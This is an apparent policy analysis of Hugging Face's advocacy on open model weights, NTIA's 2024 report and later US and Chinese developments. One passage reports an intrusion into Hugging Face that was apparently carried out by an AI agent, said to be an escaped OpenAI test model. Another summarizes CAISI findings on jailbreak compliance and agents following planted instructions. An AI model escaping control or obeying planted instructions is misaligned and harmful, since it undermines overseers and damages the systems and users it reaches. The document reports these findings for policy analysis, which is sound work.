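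Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, cited Hugging Face's response in a letter to Delangue (2026). The company had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It had also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether it had tried to do so, and how many such tools it had found and removed. In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026).

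The company's technical argument has some merit. Each Space is a program that somebody else wrote, and it may handle pictures and text in its own way, so a single filter might not work for all of them. Still, the few Spaces that did check their output mostly used the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face could require something similar in every public image editor, though this would block some legitimate erotic art.

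Hugging Face could also test Spaces, the apps it hosts, from outside. In an August update to its project page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce NCII. The group had run it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A developer could add this ability after a Space passed, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test.

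In 2024, Hugging Face told NTIA that automatic moderation is easy to bypass, can discriminate and relies on people doing distressing work to label examples. These are real problems, but developers of closed models already deal with them, and Hugging Face takes on much the same role when it runs a model for the public.

### Malicious files

Some uploads can harm the computers that open them, because older formats for storing weights can contain program code that runs when somebody loads the model. Hugging Face helped create the safetensors format, which stores only the numbers, and its comment to NTIA mentioned the format as an example of open development improving security. This is one of the more reliable controls in the comment because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. However, it protects only people who use the format, and it doesn't affect what the model generates.

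Datasets can carry attacks too. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Bruce Gil (2026) of Gizmodo reported that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads and let the attacker run code on one of the company's servers. Hugging Face said that an AI agent had carried out the whole campaign, and that the company had used AI to detect and analyze the attack. CNN then reported that the intruder was an OpenAI test model that had escaped. A content policy can't prevent this kind of attack, because the damage happens while the platform is processing the file.

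### The value of a central platform

Hugging Face's best reply to the objection about copies is that availability is a matter of degree. It told NTIA that good platform governance can lower risk by "drastically reducing availability." Most people use whatever is easy to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, also told Stokel-Walker, speaking as a critic, that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone.

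Suppose 10,000 people would download a nudifying model from a well-known site, but only 300 would bother to find a torrent. Removing the model from the site would prevent 97% of the downloads, although existing copies would remain. With a model that could help someone design a pathogen, the 300 who persist are the people to worry about, so preventing the other 9,700 downloads achieves much less.

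NTIA noted that if the government ever restricted certain weights, it could require platforms to withhold them or offer them only in select cases. The agency thought existing laws, such as export control law, might provide the authority, but it didn't examine the legal question in detail. Such an order would make Hugging Face enforce restrictions it had argued against, and the company would need to recognize altered copies as well as exact ones. The order also wouldn't stop a developer from publishing weights by torrent, as Mistral and xAI had done, or a host in another country from offering them.

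A platform's controls are therefore best suited to harms that many people commit because doing so is easy. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is one such harm, yet in 2026 Hugging Face's own servers were running apps that would turn a stranger's photograph into a fake nude on request.

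## What NTIA recommended and how it used Hugging Face's comment

NTIA considered ordering platforms to withhold certain models, among other measures. In its July 2024 report, the agency compared three government approaches to open weights: restricting them, monitoring them and preparing to act, or accepting or promoting them. It recommended monitoring and preparing to act.

### The three options

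The government could restrict open models by forbidding developers to publish certain weights, controlling the weights' export, licensing the firms that receive them or requiring a staged release. An agency could also review a model's license before the developer published the weights. The main benefits NTIA saw in restrictions were that fewer people could adapt a dangerous model, such as one trained on biological data, and that rival countries would find it harder to build on American work.

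NTIA weighed this against the loss to research on safety and bias, and the chance that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules. Foreign developers could also keep publishing their own weights. A badly drafted rule could miss existing harms, because people make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with models far smaller than the ones the executive order covered.

Several commenters also told NTIA that the First Amendment might protect model weights in the way it had protected the source code of an encryption program. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded federal courts that this code was speech, which limited the government's power to control its export. NTIA also cited the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies any general right to distribute weights. In an endnote, NTIA suggested that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it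 depended on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control.

Accepting or promoting openness ranged from doing nothing to subsidizing open models and favoring them in government purchasing. It would burden developers the least, and NTIA expected it to mainly benefit innovation and research. But the government would learn less about the risks as they developed, and subsidies might make some of those risks worse.

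NTIA warned that monitoring would need a lot of money, that disclosure requirements could burden small companies, and that a poorly run program might use up public funds without reducing the risks much. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA recommended monitoring open models mainly because it didn't think there was enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make evidence harder to collect, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about open models by using them. Monitoring kept open the option of restricting future classes of models if their risks outweighed their benefits by enough.

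This reasoning is sound for models similar to those already released. It is weaker for a model with a new and dangerous ability, because a government that delays a release can still allow it later, but it can't undo a release.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that delaying a release for a year costs society *B* in lost benefits. The model has a probability *p* of being dangerous enough to cause harm *H*, and testers with private access would discover the danger during that year with probability *q*. If discovering the danger prevents the harm, the delay is worthwhile when:

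q × p × H > B

Suppose *B* is $1 billion, *p* is 1% and *H* is $500 billion. If the testers would find half of such dangers, the left side is $2.5 billion and the delay is worthwhile. If they would find only a tenth, the left side is $500 million and the delay costs more than it saves. The figures are invented, but they show that whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on how much testers can learn without a public release.

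NTIA's argument about collecting evidence relies on the assumption that researchers can't learn enough without open weights. Yet in another endnote, NTIA acknowledged that there may be other ways to get similar research benefits. It quoted RAND as saying that structured access, in which a developer controls who can do what with a model, can provide many of the benefits of open weights with less risk. This is also the best answer to Hugging Face's argument about outside testing, but NTIA didn't return to it when it weighed the three options.

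### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

The first of the plan's three steps was to collect evidence. The government would set standards for testing and audits, do its own research and fund outside research. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and, "if appropriate," compel them. The audits would focus on closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, since these closed models give the earliest warning of what open models will be able to do. The AI Safety Institute, a new body within the standards agency NIST, was already planning to test leading models before and after release.

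NTIA also said the government should set criteria for which dual-use models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights, and should make the results public where possible. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had recommended something close to this a year earlier, at the House committee hearing where Delangue also testified. The recommendation got little attention in July 2024, but it probably would have affected developers of large open models more than any of the others.

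The government would also keep a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate things outside its own software, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

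In the evaluation step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also estimate what NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one. The government would need lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers for this work.

Crossing a threshold wouldn't automatically lead to restrictions. NTIA said officials should consider acting when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could then ban a model completely, or let people use it only on the developer's computers. They could also leave the weights unrestricted and address the risks in other ways, with better filters for phishing emails, tighter control of dangerous materials or help for victims. NTIA thought the most effective measures would often be ones that didn't restrict the weights.

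### One cell of the weapons grid

In an appendix, NTIA showed how the plan might work for one risk, that AI makes it possible for more people to build a weapon. It used two indicators: how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials. Each combination has a list of responses for officials to consider:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: limit the release of weights, and the use of closed models, for certain kinds of model
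- 2: make certain materials harder to get
- 3: guard against customers fine-tuning closed models on dangerous data, such as some biological data

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
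| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose testers find that a language model would enable someone with a specialized master's degree to make a certain weapon. The materials come from a specialty supplier that is legally required only to keep track of purchases. That is light regulation, so the entry is "1 or 2", meaning the responsible agency should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. In NTIA's own worked example, the supplier is under no legal restrictions, and the entry is the same.

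If the agency chooses the materials and requires both buyers and sellers to have licenses, the case moves to the bottom row, where the entry for a master's degree is 0. The weights can stay public. Hugging Face could have used this example to show how a government might reduce a danger without restricting open models.

But if the next model enables a hobbyist to do the same thing, the relevant entry is the one for a hobbyist in the bottom row, which is 1. The law already controls the materials tightly, so the only response left would be to restrict the models. Controls on materials can therefore postpone a decision about weights without removing the need for one.

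The grid omits whether people can already download a model with the same ability. If they can, restricting a new one achieves little, as NTIA explained at length elsewhere in the report. An agency that used the grid as printed might therefore restrict a new model that adds little risk. NTIA did say that the template only showed how decisions might work, and that experts would have to write the real templates.

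The plan might have been needed as early as May 2025, when Anthropic worried that Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical training. That concern corresponds roughly to the grid's hobbyist column. Significant help is less than what the grid describes, but it is the kind of early warning that was supposed to start a review of similar open models before their release.

### Hugging Face in the endnotes

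Of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's report, eight cite Hugging Face's comment and three cite Solaiman's paper on the gradient of release. One note cites both.

| Note | What NTIA was saying | What it cited | How well the source fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | People who have downloaded weights can pass them on | Comment: people share weights directly, through platforms and by torrent | Well |
| 23 | Developers can release models with varying levels of openness | Solaiman's paper | Well, though many commenters agreed |
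| 25 | Staged releases take different amounts of time | Solaiman's paper: serious research takes weeks, months or years | Well |
| 32 | Open models gain closed models' abilities within months or years | Comment: "Timelines vary" | Cited as a qualification |
| 152 | Open weights help people find bias | Comment: "maximally open systems" help, and poor documentation hinders | Partly, since the company meant data and tests too |
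| 164 | Weights are only one component of openness | Solaiman's paper and six pages of the comment | Well |
| 181 | The effect on market concentration needs more study | Comment: open models run on more kinds of hardware | Partly, since the company was more confident |
| 192 | More people can reproduce and check research | Comment: openness allows scrutiny and reproduction | Well |
| 216 | The harms and benefits of any specific use are very uncertain | Comment: the risks mostly resemble those of other software | Poorly |
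| 254 | The main benefits of openness are in innovation and research | Two pages of the comment | Well |

In note 32, NTIA cited Hugging Face's sentence after "But see," which lawyers use to introduce a source that supports the opposite view. It cited Meta and EleutherAI the same way because they also thought the delay was hard to estimate. NTIA didn't use Hugging Face's statement, one page earlier in its comment, that comparable open models had followed all recent prominent closed ones, though this would have supported NTIA's point.

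Of the notes citing Hugging Face's comment, note 216 fits its source least well. Hugging Face had written that in most cases the risks of open weights are "broadly similar to any other part of a software system" and depend on context. NTIA cited this reassuring claim for a sentence about uncertainty, alongside OpenAI's remarks on catastrophic risk. NTIA also cited page 10, but the passage is on page 5.

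NTIA cites Hugging Face's comment only once in the chapter on policy, in note 254. The citation supports an advantage of accepting or promoting openness, an option NTIA did not choose.

NTIA didn't cite Hugging Face's comment in some places where a reader would expect it. Note 30 lists commenters who wanted NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, and quotes 17 of them, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Hugging Face made the same argument but isn't on the list. NTIA also didn't cite the comment in its passage on audits, although outside testing was the company's best argument. One note to that passage mentions Hugging Face, but only in the title of an article about malicious models that a security firm had found on the platform. NTIA cited the article for the benefits of scrutiny by a global community.

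### Citation, agreement and influence

NTIA cited Hugging Face's comment in eight notes, a respectable number given that it received 332 comments. It cited the Center for Democracy & Technology's comment in 12 notes, RAND's in nine and OpenAI's in two. These counts are weak evidence of who changed the agency's mind, because writers often decide what to say and then look for a source, and almost nobody disputes most of the sentences NTIA took from Hugging Face.

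NTIA and Hugging Face also agreed on points for which NTIA cited someone else or no one. Both thought outside auditors need access to weights, distrusted a single numerical threshold, and saw that small models were already causing serious harm. These ideas were common by early 2024, so NTIA may have reached them without being persuaded by Hugging Face.

To show that Hugging Face influenced the report, we would need to find something in it that NTIA probably wouldn't have written without the company's comment. I would look first at proposals that few others made, and these are evidence against its influence. For example, Hugging Face suggested extending the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to include the exact version of any AI model inside it. If someone discovered a fault in a model, a hospital could check the list to see whether its software was affected.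 NTIA had helped develop these lists for ordinary software a few years earlier, so the idea should have been easy to adopt, but NTIA didn't recommend it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was probably the commenter closest to NTIA's final position. It said the Commerce Department should not impose export controls on these models yet, but should prepare controls to use if the danger grew. NTIA quoted that passage in note 216 and applied much the same reasoning to open weights generally in its recommendation.

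Hugging Face may have influenced NTIA more through research than through its comment. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the paper on marginal risk, appears in 15 of NTIA's notes, and NTIA took its definition of societal risk from the paper. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face was one of 25 authors, so the company can claim only a little credit for the paper's effect on policy. Solaiman's paper had also reached the agency before the inquiry opened. NTIA's report would probably look much the same if Hugging Face had never filed its comment.

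### What the company asked for and what it got

| Subject | Hugging Face | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting weights | Target uses, with narrow policies where goals conflict | Not now, but keep the option |
| Reporting | Start with a voluntary system | Encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them if appropriate |
| Tests before release | Guidelines for safe design | Criteria for which models need testing before release |
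| Closed models | Strong transparency rules for all commercial products | Audits of the most advanced closed models |
| Lead agency | NIST, with more money | Many agencies, with testing at NIST |
| Research | Public money, computing power and access | Much the same |

NTIA recommended no limits on publishing model weights, which was the result that mattered most to Hugging Face's business. Its position on audits also favored the company. The agency wanted audits mainly for closed models that were more capable than the open ones, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have paid most of the cost.

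Hugging Face and NTIA disagreed more about whether reporting should be mandatory. Hugging Face supported some mandates. It wanted them to vary with how people use a model, and it thought anyone who met a basic threshold should have to disclose something. But it asked the government to start with voluntary reports because it considered the science of evaluation immature. NTIA agreed about the science but still wanted the power to require reports. NTIA's position is stronger because developers can easily stay out of a voluntary system.

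NTIA kept the option to restrict open models, and this position is harder to compare with Hugging Face's. In its comment, the company never said that the government should rule out restrictions forever, and its call for narrow policies leaves room for some. But it gave no example of a general-purpose model whose weights should stay private, and no test for recognizing one. NTIA didn't name such a model either, though it did describe a procedure for finding one.

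### Reactions

NTIA's publicity was more favorable to open models than its report was. NTIA (2024) announced that it was "embracing openness," and its fact sheet described the recommendations as supporting wide availability. O'Brien (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reported that the White House was coming out in favor of open-source AI. Readers of those accounts could easily miss that the report found too little evidence to decide the question either way.

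Groups that favored openness were pleased with the report. The Open Technology Institute, a program of the think tank New America, welcomed its broad approach in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, called the report a "careful assessment" and praised the decision to preserve existing openness. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, called it "forward-thinking," as was to be expected since Hugging Face was a member.

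Civil liberties groups had a different reason to like the report. In *NTIA’s Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, thought NTIA had struck a reasonable balance, as the title suggests. He began with the 2023 statement in which AI executives and researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, and noted the objection that such fears distract from more pressing harms.

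Groups that wanted limits on open weights got much less from NTIA. It put off deciding on the Center for AI Policy's request to keep high-risk weights private, and cited the group's comment only once, for its estimate of the gap between open and closed models. NTIA didn't cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's comment, although it shared the institute's concern that nobody can take back a release. Testing closed models for early warnings could address that concern, but only if the government did the testing and could act before open models caught up.

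### What became of the plan

In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. This was the kind of early warning NTIA wanted, though the companies took part voluntarily. In September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report regularly on very large training runs and the results of safety tests, but it hadn't finished the rule when the Biden administration ended.

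In January 2025, the department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights because it had concluded that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when people could download an equally capable model. In May, before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

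NTIA's plan lost much of its support when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, his first day in office. In an endnote on collecting evidence, NTIA had pointed to section 4.2(a) of the order, which provided for the government to obtain red-teaming results from developers of certain models. Without the order, no one had instructions to collect those results. Because NTIA had only made recommendations, the new administration had no obligation to build the portfolio of risks and thresholds.

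Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that it was based in the United States and France. In its March 2025 submission on the new administration's AI Action Plan, it introduced itself as a "U.S. company" (Hugging Face, 2025). The plan, published that July, encouraged open models.

Some of the testing continued. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more responsibility for national security and foreign AI. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to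 follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

The evaluation is good evidence for Hugging Face's claim to NTIA that public weights let a government test a foreign company's model without asking for permission or warning the company. A closed Chinese model would be much harder to examine this thoroughly.

But CAISI was comparing Chinese models with American ones, whereas NTIA had wanted to know what danger open weights add beyond that of closed models. The 94% figure doesn't measure that added danger. It describes the model as DeepSeek trained it, and anyone who has the weights of a model with stronger safeguards can train those safeguards out. The result on planted instructions matters more to ordinary users, such as a company whose AI agent reads email from strangers, because they want the safeguards to work.

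Some members of Congress wanted to go further than NTIA and make its idea of testing before release a legal duty. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. Releasing a model openly would count as deployment, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

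The bill uses the revoked order's compute threshold, so, like the order, it would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China who publishes weights there for anyone to download. NTIA had warned that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones, which is a bigger obstacle now that the best open-weight models are Chinese.

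## Competition and national interest as reasons for openness

The rise of Chinese open-weight models has also changed the half of Hugging Face's case that concerns economic opportunity and power. The company has argued since 2023 that open models help smaller firms compete, prevent a few large firms from controlling AI and serve American interests. Delangue told the House committee that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests," according to VentureBeat. A government could accept these arguments and still think that publishing weights makes AI more dangerous.

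### Data, suppliers and hardware

Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that high-quality data was likely to be the next source of monopoly, because the cost of training was falling. A business that sends its work to a closed model may be giving the developer valuable data. If it runs an open model instead, it keeps the data and can pool it with others on terms it chooses. For example, twenty clinics could jointly fine-tune a model on their letters without giving any of the letters to a large AI company.

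Open weights also reduce dependence on one supplier. NTIA explained in an endnote that a company that builds its product around one developer's API may have to rebuild the product to change models. A company that downloads a model can keep the weights forever and move to another cloud provider. But models go out of date quickly, and a company that wants the next one still needs the developer to publish it.

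The third advantage is that open models can run on cheaper hardware. Programmers have adapted them to run on a single graphics chip or even an ordinary processor, partly by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on many laptops. The same method would shrink a model with 405 billion weights to about 200 gigabytes, so the largest models still need expensive machines.

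Hugging Face acknowledged that open technology saves money, but that its advantage over a managed service depends on having enough skilled staff. A clinic with no engineer, for example, may be better off with a managed API.

### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Hugging Face compared open models with open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial programs, to show how much openness could be worth. It gave that software's demand-side value as $8.8 trillion and its supply-side value as more than $4 billion. It concluded that money put into open technology "pays off over 1000x" elsewhere in the economy.

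The figures come from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research. As The Decoder explained, the researchers used one dataset on open-source code in companies' products and another on code in their websites. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it to get $8.8 trillion, the total cost if every company had to write its own copy of every package it uses.

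$8.8 trillion ÷ $4.15 billion ≈ 2,120

Both totals use the same cost for each package, so this ratio is the average number of companies using a package, weighted by what each package costs to write. It isn't a return on investment. If a program costs $1,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it, the method values it at $2 million, even if those companies would have bought it for $5 each.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objected that if free software disappeared, other firms would write replacements and sell them. The working paper he criticized covers that possibility in an appendix, where one firm rebuilds each package and charges for it, and the total falls to $177 million. That is less than the cost of writing the software once, so it probably understates what users gain. But the study's estimates range from $177 million to $8.8 trillion depending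 on the method, so nobody should use them to promise a particular payoff.

The study also covers software that many companies already use. Someone funding a new open project can't know whether many companies will use it or nobody will want it.

The comparison is weaker still for AI models. If a model costs $10 million to train and 2,000 companies download it, the study's method would value it at $20 billion. Without it, though, nearly all of those companies would have paid for a closed model rather than trained their own. If the open model saves each of them $20,000 a year, the total saving is $40 million a year, which is four times the cost of training but far less than $20 billion. That would still be an excellent investment, and since the developer collects little of the saving, it is a good reason for public funding.

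A year later, Hugging Face made the claim stronger. Its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan told the White House that there was an estimated "2000x multiplier effect" and that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion. It no longer explained that the two numbers were supply-side and demand-side values. The submission's claim that the average country would lose 2.2% of its GDP without open-source contributions is more believable. Hugging Face also cited a survey in which 51% of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, compared with 41% of the others, though the difference may be because the companies using open tools had better engineers.

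### Competition below the frontier

NTIA agreed with part of the argument. It compared AI models to books and television shows, which cost a lot to make and very little to copy. A few companies tend to dominate markets for such products, because the most successful can spend the most on their next product.

NTIA thought open weights would mainly help companies that build products on models. A startup could offer a legal research tool without paying to train a model or relying on an API that a large competitor might cut off. Open models could also serve small communities that big companies don't find profitable. And they would give businesses more models to choose from, which matters because if every employer screened applicants with the same model, the same person might be rejected everywhere. NTIA added that one very popular open model could cause the same problem.

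Hugging Face didn't expect open weights to change competition much among the companies building the most advanced models, because those models need so much computing power. The planners of the National AI Research Resource had requested $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Meta was expected to spend more than $7 billion on graphics chips in 2024 alone, around 16 times that annual amount.

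Hugging Face's point that users of open models can keep their data to themselves also implies a disadvantage for open developers. The developer of a closed model can learn from its users' conversations, but when a clinic uses an open model and keeps its letters private, the model's developer doesn't see them.

NTIA therefore warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is. A hundred companies might sell different chatbots that all use the same few models and rent computers from the same three cloud providers. In an endnote, NTIA cited a report in which Microsoft explained why it would offer Meta's Llama 2 even though this might hurt its partner OpenAI. Microsoft said that offering a choice of models would help it remain the main cloud platform for AI work.

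Two years later, NTIA looks right about who can afford to compete, but it underestimated how much pressure open models would put on the leaders. The best open models are only months behind, and most come from well-funded Chinese companies, including Alibaba, which has a large cloud business. Open weights have therefore brought more competition near the frontier, but little of it comes from the small firms and universities that Hugging Face wanted to help.

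### Openness as a strategy for large firms

*Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, was harsher in its criticism. NTIA cited the paper in three of its notes. It argued that large technology companies first fought open source and later embraced it because it could help them "entrench dominance." A company that gives away its tools can set the industry's standards and get free improvements from outsiders. The paper added that running even a completely open model for public use is expensive, so whoever owns the computers still has an advantage.

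NTIA pointed to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that most developers use to build AI models, as a possible precedent. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow. According to a Brookings article that NTIA quoted, both companies benefit from public research done with the tools and from engineers who learn them at university. Meta also wrote the Llama 2 license so that the largest cloud companies would have to pay for the model.

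This is a good argument against expecting openness alone to break up concentrated markets, but it doesn't show that small firms would be better off with closed models. A startup that gets Llama for free benefits even if Meta benefits more. Hugging Face's request for public computing power and data also addresses part of the criticism, since these resources would give researchers some of what they can't get by downloading a model.

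The criticism applies more directly to Hugging Face. On POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, Delangue said open models were necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. He has since agreed to sell his company to Nvidia, one of the most powerful firms in the industry.

### NTIA's geopolitical ledger

NTIA listed effects on both sides when it considered what public American weights would mean for other countries.

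| Subject | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Other countries build on American models instead of rivals' | Rival states save the cost of training their own |
| Research | Allies can take part more easily | Rivals learn how Americans design and train models |
| Security | Closer ties with partners such as South Korea, Taiwan and Poland | Rival armed forces can use the models unseen |
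| Influence | More American say in global norms | Countries with stricter rules may set the standards first |

The most specific risk is that open models could undermine chip controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to make it harder for certain countries to train powerful models. If an American company trains such a model and publishes it, those countries get the model without needing the chips to train it. NTIA said nobody knew how much open American models were helping rival militaries, or how this compared with what those countries could do alone.

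In its comment, Hugging Face asked the government to work with allies such as the United Kingdom, Singapore and France, share reports of security incidents with them, and develop disclosure standards with other countries, including ones with different values. It didn't discuss chip controls.

NTIA assumed that America was ahead, writing that many open American models were better than most closed models from other countries. Now that the best open models are Chinese, China gets many of the benefits in the table, and restricting an ordinary American model would deprive China of very little. This makes the national-interest argument for openness stronger than it was in 2024, but only for models about as good as those people can already download. Openly releasing an American model far ahead of anything in China would help China much more, and NTIA's concern about chip controls would still apply.

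### The White House and Congress in 2025

On March 14, 2025, Hugging Face sent the White House its ideas for the AI Action Plan. *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) explained that the company used the opportunity to "(re-)assert the fundamental role" of open AI and open science. The submission's section on open source began with American leadership. Hugging Face wrote that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science," and that open-source software could help the country set global standards.

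Hugging Face also argued that open models had caught up with closed ones in some areas. Its main example was its own small model, OlympicCoder, which it said had beaten Anthropic's Claude 3.7. In one place it said OlympicCoder had won on complex math questions, and in another it said coding. Either way, beating a general model at one kind of problem doesn't show that a business could use the smaller model instead.

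Hugging Face also included a section on security, mostly about protecting the user. It recommended open models for sensitive sites with no internet connection, and said that fully open ones could help with security certification because inspectors can examine the training data. These are real advantages for a site such as a power station, but they don't address the risk that someone will download a model to hurt others.

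In May 2025, the company answered a separate request about the government's AI research plan. *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* compared open models, data and computing power to roads and electricity, and asked the government to support them as public infrastructure. In June, the company sent Congress a submission about the American Science Acceleration Project, a plan by Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. In an endorsement published by Heinrich's office, Delangue said that better access to data and computing would greatly benefit "the U.S. AI community."

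The Action Plan, released that July, made encouraging "open-source and open-weight AI" one of its top priorities, which surprised many people, according to *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* (2025). The same article called openness a key strategy for winning the AI race against China. Hugging Face got what it wanted, but it would be hard to show that the company caused this outcome. The government had published more than 10,000 responses, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025), and much larger companies also favored open models.

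### Chinese models and the argument in 2026

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face, the most of any model family. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, described how this helps Chinese developers. They publish their weights and charge little, so more people use and improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. Hugging Face had recommended the same process to the United States.

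Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face by August, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times. But Congress was already worried, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Washington to calm lawmakers after the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released a powerful open model called Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

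The industry split along commercial lines. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, warned about cheaper Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), while Huang and a group of startups defended using them. Calcalist's *Nvidia and Microsoft push Washington to protect open AI models* reported that two dozen companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter against "premature restrictions on open models." In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories combined both parts of Hugging Face's earlier case. They wrote that relying on a few closed providers weakens competition and creates single points of failure, and that open weights let more people find and fix vulnerabilities.

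Delangue told CNBC that China was clearly ahead in open models and might catch up with the leading American companies by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face CEO：中国AI已领先，美国正因“各自为战”落后* (2026). He blamed American companies for working separately instead of sharing. As in 2023, he wanted the government to regulate applications rather than weights. Stan pointed out that this argument serves Delangue's own company.

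Delangue's best evidence was the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The company needed to analyze the attack without sending private data to anyone else, so it ran an open model, Nvidia's version of a Chinese one, on its own computers. Asked about a possible ban on Chinese models, Delangue said it would weaken the people defending against attacks, according to *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), a report from the Chinese state media outlet 国际在线. He added that running a modified Chinese model inside the United States was completely safe.

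The incident shows why a defender might need an open model, though a good American one would have worked just as well. Delangue's claim about safety goes too far, because running a model locally keeps the data from going to China but doesn't change how the model behaves, and DeepSeek's models had done badly in the government's security tests. Delangue also had a commercial reason to stress the subject. Quartz (2026) reported that he expected AI cybersecurity to become a huge market in which "probably open models will be kings."

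Congress has moved toward promoting American open models and discouraging Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in September would do both, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open models and have no American alternative at the same price and performance. The report's first set of recommendations was titled "Build the American Alternative."

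The committee compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. A company can replace a downloaded model far more easily than a carrier can replace its towers, as Hugging Face's argument about suppliers suggests, but it would still need an alternative model. The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models. If so, keeping weights private protects an American lead less than NTIA's assessment implies, because competitors can learn from a closed model's answers.

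### How the company's case changed

Hugging Face made its clearest formal statement of the national-interest argument in its March 2026 submission to the Energy Department. The department had asked how to train 100,000 scientists and engineers for the Genesis Mission, its program for using AI in science. Hugging Face called the program a chance to "strengthen U.S. dominance in AI" and proposed that every project the department funds publish its data, models and tests by default. It said this would put the country "ahead of China and proprietary platforms."

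| Text | Main reason for openness | Misuse | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| House testimony, 2023 | Safety, accountability and shared progress | Mentioned in writing, with safeguards | Discussed in answer to a question |
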